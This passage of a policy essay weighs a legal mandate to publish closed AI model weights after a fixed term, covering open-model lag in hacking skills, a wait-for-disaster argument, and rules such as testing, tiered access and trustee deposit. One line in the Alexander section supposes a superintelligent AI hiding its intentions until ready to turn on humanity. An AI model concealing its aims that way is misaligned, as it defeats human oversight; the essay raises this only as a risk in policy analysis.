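Closed developers also argue from added risk when it helps their case. Anthropic objected to the June order partly by arguing that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, offered the same capability. That month, Lawfare described open models as already "extremely useful" for organising attacks, which weakens the case for withholding closed ones.

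This reasoning favours a mandate with a long term. If open models follow the frontier within months, they will already be able to do most of what a two-year-old closed model can do when its weights are released, so the release would add little danger and little benefit. But the average lag doesn't measure how far open models trail in a particular skill. If their makers all removed the most dangerous biology from their training data, as Moonshot did with hacking data, a two-year-old closed model could be the first public model with that knowledge. Testers should therefore examine each dangerous skill separately.

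### How much warning the lag provides

In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, published on 1 December 2026, the NCSC warned organisations to reassess their risks. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* explains that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking exercise built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In July, AISI found that the best open model trailed the best closed models in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten the year before. If that lag holds, people will be able to download a model with hacking skills similar to those two models' between April and July 2027.

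The lag can also disappear when an open developer trains a model for a particular skill. Z.ai trained its next model, GLM-5.3, to find flaws in software. In August it scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, higher than GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The two American models still beat it on a test of turning flaws into working attacks.

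A few months are enough to update a web browser, but not to replace a water company's control systems, let alone to stockpile vaccines against a virus nobody has seen. The same lag may therefore be adequate in one field and useless in another, so a law that set a single term for every model would set the wrong term for at least one field.

One advantage of a mandate over voluntary release is that defenders would know the publication date in advance. If a trustee holds a model that is due for publication on 1 March 2029, a government can test it in 2027, list the weaknesses it finds and press companies to repair them before the deadline. Nobody gets that notice before Moonshot or Z.ai publishes a model, and a mandated date would not stop those companies from releasing their own models sooner.

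### Reacting after the first disaster

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that society can wait to ban open weights. Democracies strongly resist measures to prevent a threat, he writes, but react forcefully once it has hurt someone, as they did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He predicts that criminals will use open models to hack people and cause billions of dollars in damage, and that governments will then ban open weights long before the internet collapses.

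He makes the same case about biological terrorism. Most such attacks fail, and the median number of deaths in Wikipedia's list of them is zero. He reasons that AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, so a small AI-assisted attack should frighten governments into acting before a large one becomes possible. But he thinks it would be foolish to wait for a first incident when the risk is a superintelligent AI turning on humanity, because such an AI would hide its intentions until it was ready.

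Alexander also supplies what he considers the best counterargument. Biological attacks are so rare, and AI improves so fast, that nobody may try one in the interval between twofold and thousandfold help. A simple calculation shows how much depends on the numbers. Suppose there is one serious attempt every two years on average, at random times, and AI crosses the interval in a year. The chance of no attempt in that year, and so no warning, is

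e^(−0.5) ≈ 61%.

Alexander expects AI to make attempts more frequent as well as more deadly. If attempts become three times as common, the chance of no warning falls to e^(−1.5) ≈ 22%. But an attempt serves as a warning only if investigators discover that AI helped. If they discover this in half of cases, the chance of no useful warning rises to 47%. These rates are invented, and nobody knows the true ones, but the risk that no warning comes is hard to dismiss under any plausible rates.

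Even if governments reacted promptly to a disaster, nobody could recall the models already published. Waiting for a disaster before acting works only if the models published by then can cause a small disaster but not a large one.

Alexander concludes that opponents of open weights should save their political capital, and that supporters deserve the chance to prove him wrong. He is arguing for tolerating voluntary release, whereas a mandate would also force developers to publish models whose release they expected to cause a disaster.

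### Combining release with protection against danger

Few people would want a mandate with no exceptions. The main ways to soften it differ in who decides when it applies and in how easily a reluctant developer could avoid publishing.

| Rule | Who decides | Most serious error | How a developer could stay closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release unless dangerous | A regulator, using test results | Publishing a dangerous model | Exaggerate a dangerous skill, or add one |
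| Release after testing | A testing agency, within a time limit | Missing a danger under time pressure | Slow the tests down |
| Tiered access | Whoever approves the users | A leak by an approved user | Approve only friendly customers |
| Deposit without publication | The trustee and the government | Theft or government abuse of the copies | No trick needed |

AI Frontiers proposes that governments permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if evidence shows, with a minimum level of confidence, that it poses an unacceptable risk they can't reduce by less burdensome means. This standard concerns developers who want to publish. It would be too weak a safeguard under a mandate, because a developer with private doubts would have to publish unless somebody could prove the doubts were justified.

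How often a regulator mistakenly publishes a dangerous model depends on how good its tests are. Suppose it judges 50 models a year, one of which is truly dangerous. If its tests catch 95% of dangerous models, it will publish one about every 20 years, compared with about every five years if they catch 80%. If the tests also wrongly flag 5% of the harmless models, two or three a year will stay secret until a retest clears them.

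The developer also has a financial incentive to make a model look dangerous. In the running example, with a one-year term, an extra year of exclusivity is worth about $253 million to the developer. Teaching a model to find software flaws, as Z.ai did, might cost far less. A company could add the skill, sell it to security firms and then cite it as the reason the whole model must stay closed.

The best protection against this is to exempt only the dangerous ability, so that the developer would still have to publish a version of the model without it, much as Moonshot did voluntarily. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training, which might make such abilities easier to remove. Where an ability can't be removed cleanly, the regulator could charge a yearly fee equal to the profit from continued secrecy and review the exemption each year. A second extra year would be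 worth only $76 million in the example, so the temptation would fade as the model aged. Developers whose models really were dangerous would dislike the fee, since they would be paying for secrecy the state had ordered.

Z.ai has tried releasing a model's weights after a short testing period. It gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners about two weeks before publishing the weights. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, the weights came out on 25 August, three days before the company's own deadline. The partners had time to look for urgent problems, but Z.ai chose both the partners and the date, and could have ignored whatever the partners found.

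The most important detail of a law would be what happens if the testers haven't finished on time. If the model is then published automatically, an agency with too few staff will let dangerous models through. If it stays secret, the developer benefits from any delay, including lost documents and unanswered emails. Legislators could avoid most of this problem by having the trustee test the model during the exclusive term, when the trustee already holds a copy and the developer can't obstruct the tests. The trustee should test again shortly before publication, because the danger may have changed. Between 2027 and 2029, for example, better software for steering a model could make it more dangerous, while repairs to the systems it could once attack would make it less so.

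Özcan and colleagues propose tiers, in which more capable models face stricter conditions and some weights might go only to verified users for approved purposes. They compare this restriction with restricted access to medical databases. Restricted access would suit university researchers well, but a leak like that of Meta's first LLaMA model becomes more likely as the number of users grows. If each approved user has a 1% chance a year of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak a year is about 10% with ten users and about 87% with 200.

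Offering supervised use of the model on the developer's servers avoids leaking the weights, but it makes users customers of a closed service again. If the developer decided who got access, it could exclude competitors and critics while still claiming to share its model. A public body should therefore approve users, and it should do so quickly because some will need access during an attack. Hugging Face, for example, was attacked over a weekend, when a committee would have been too slow to help.

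Under deposit without publication, a trustee would keep the weights secret indefinitely. This would give up most of the benefits of openness in return for safety, but the trustee could still test the weights, preserve models that a bankrupt company might lose, and examine a model after an accident. Since nothing would be published, the duty to deposit could also safely apply to unreleased models. OpenAI encrypted the prototype from the Hugging Face intrusion and cut off its own researchers' access to it. If a copy had been deposited, independent investigators could have studied what went wrong.

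This rule would not help the clinic or the company in Lisbon. It would also worsen the concentration of power that troubles Buterin, because a government could gain access to every frontier model, including ones the public has never heard of. Giving a court or a university an essential part of the split key would reduce that danger. The law could also let the trustee publish a model once the public could already download one with the same dangerous capabilities. Publication would then add very little risk and would mainly benefit researchers studying that particular model.
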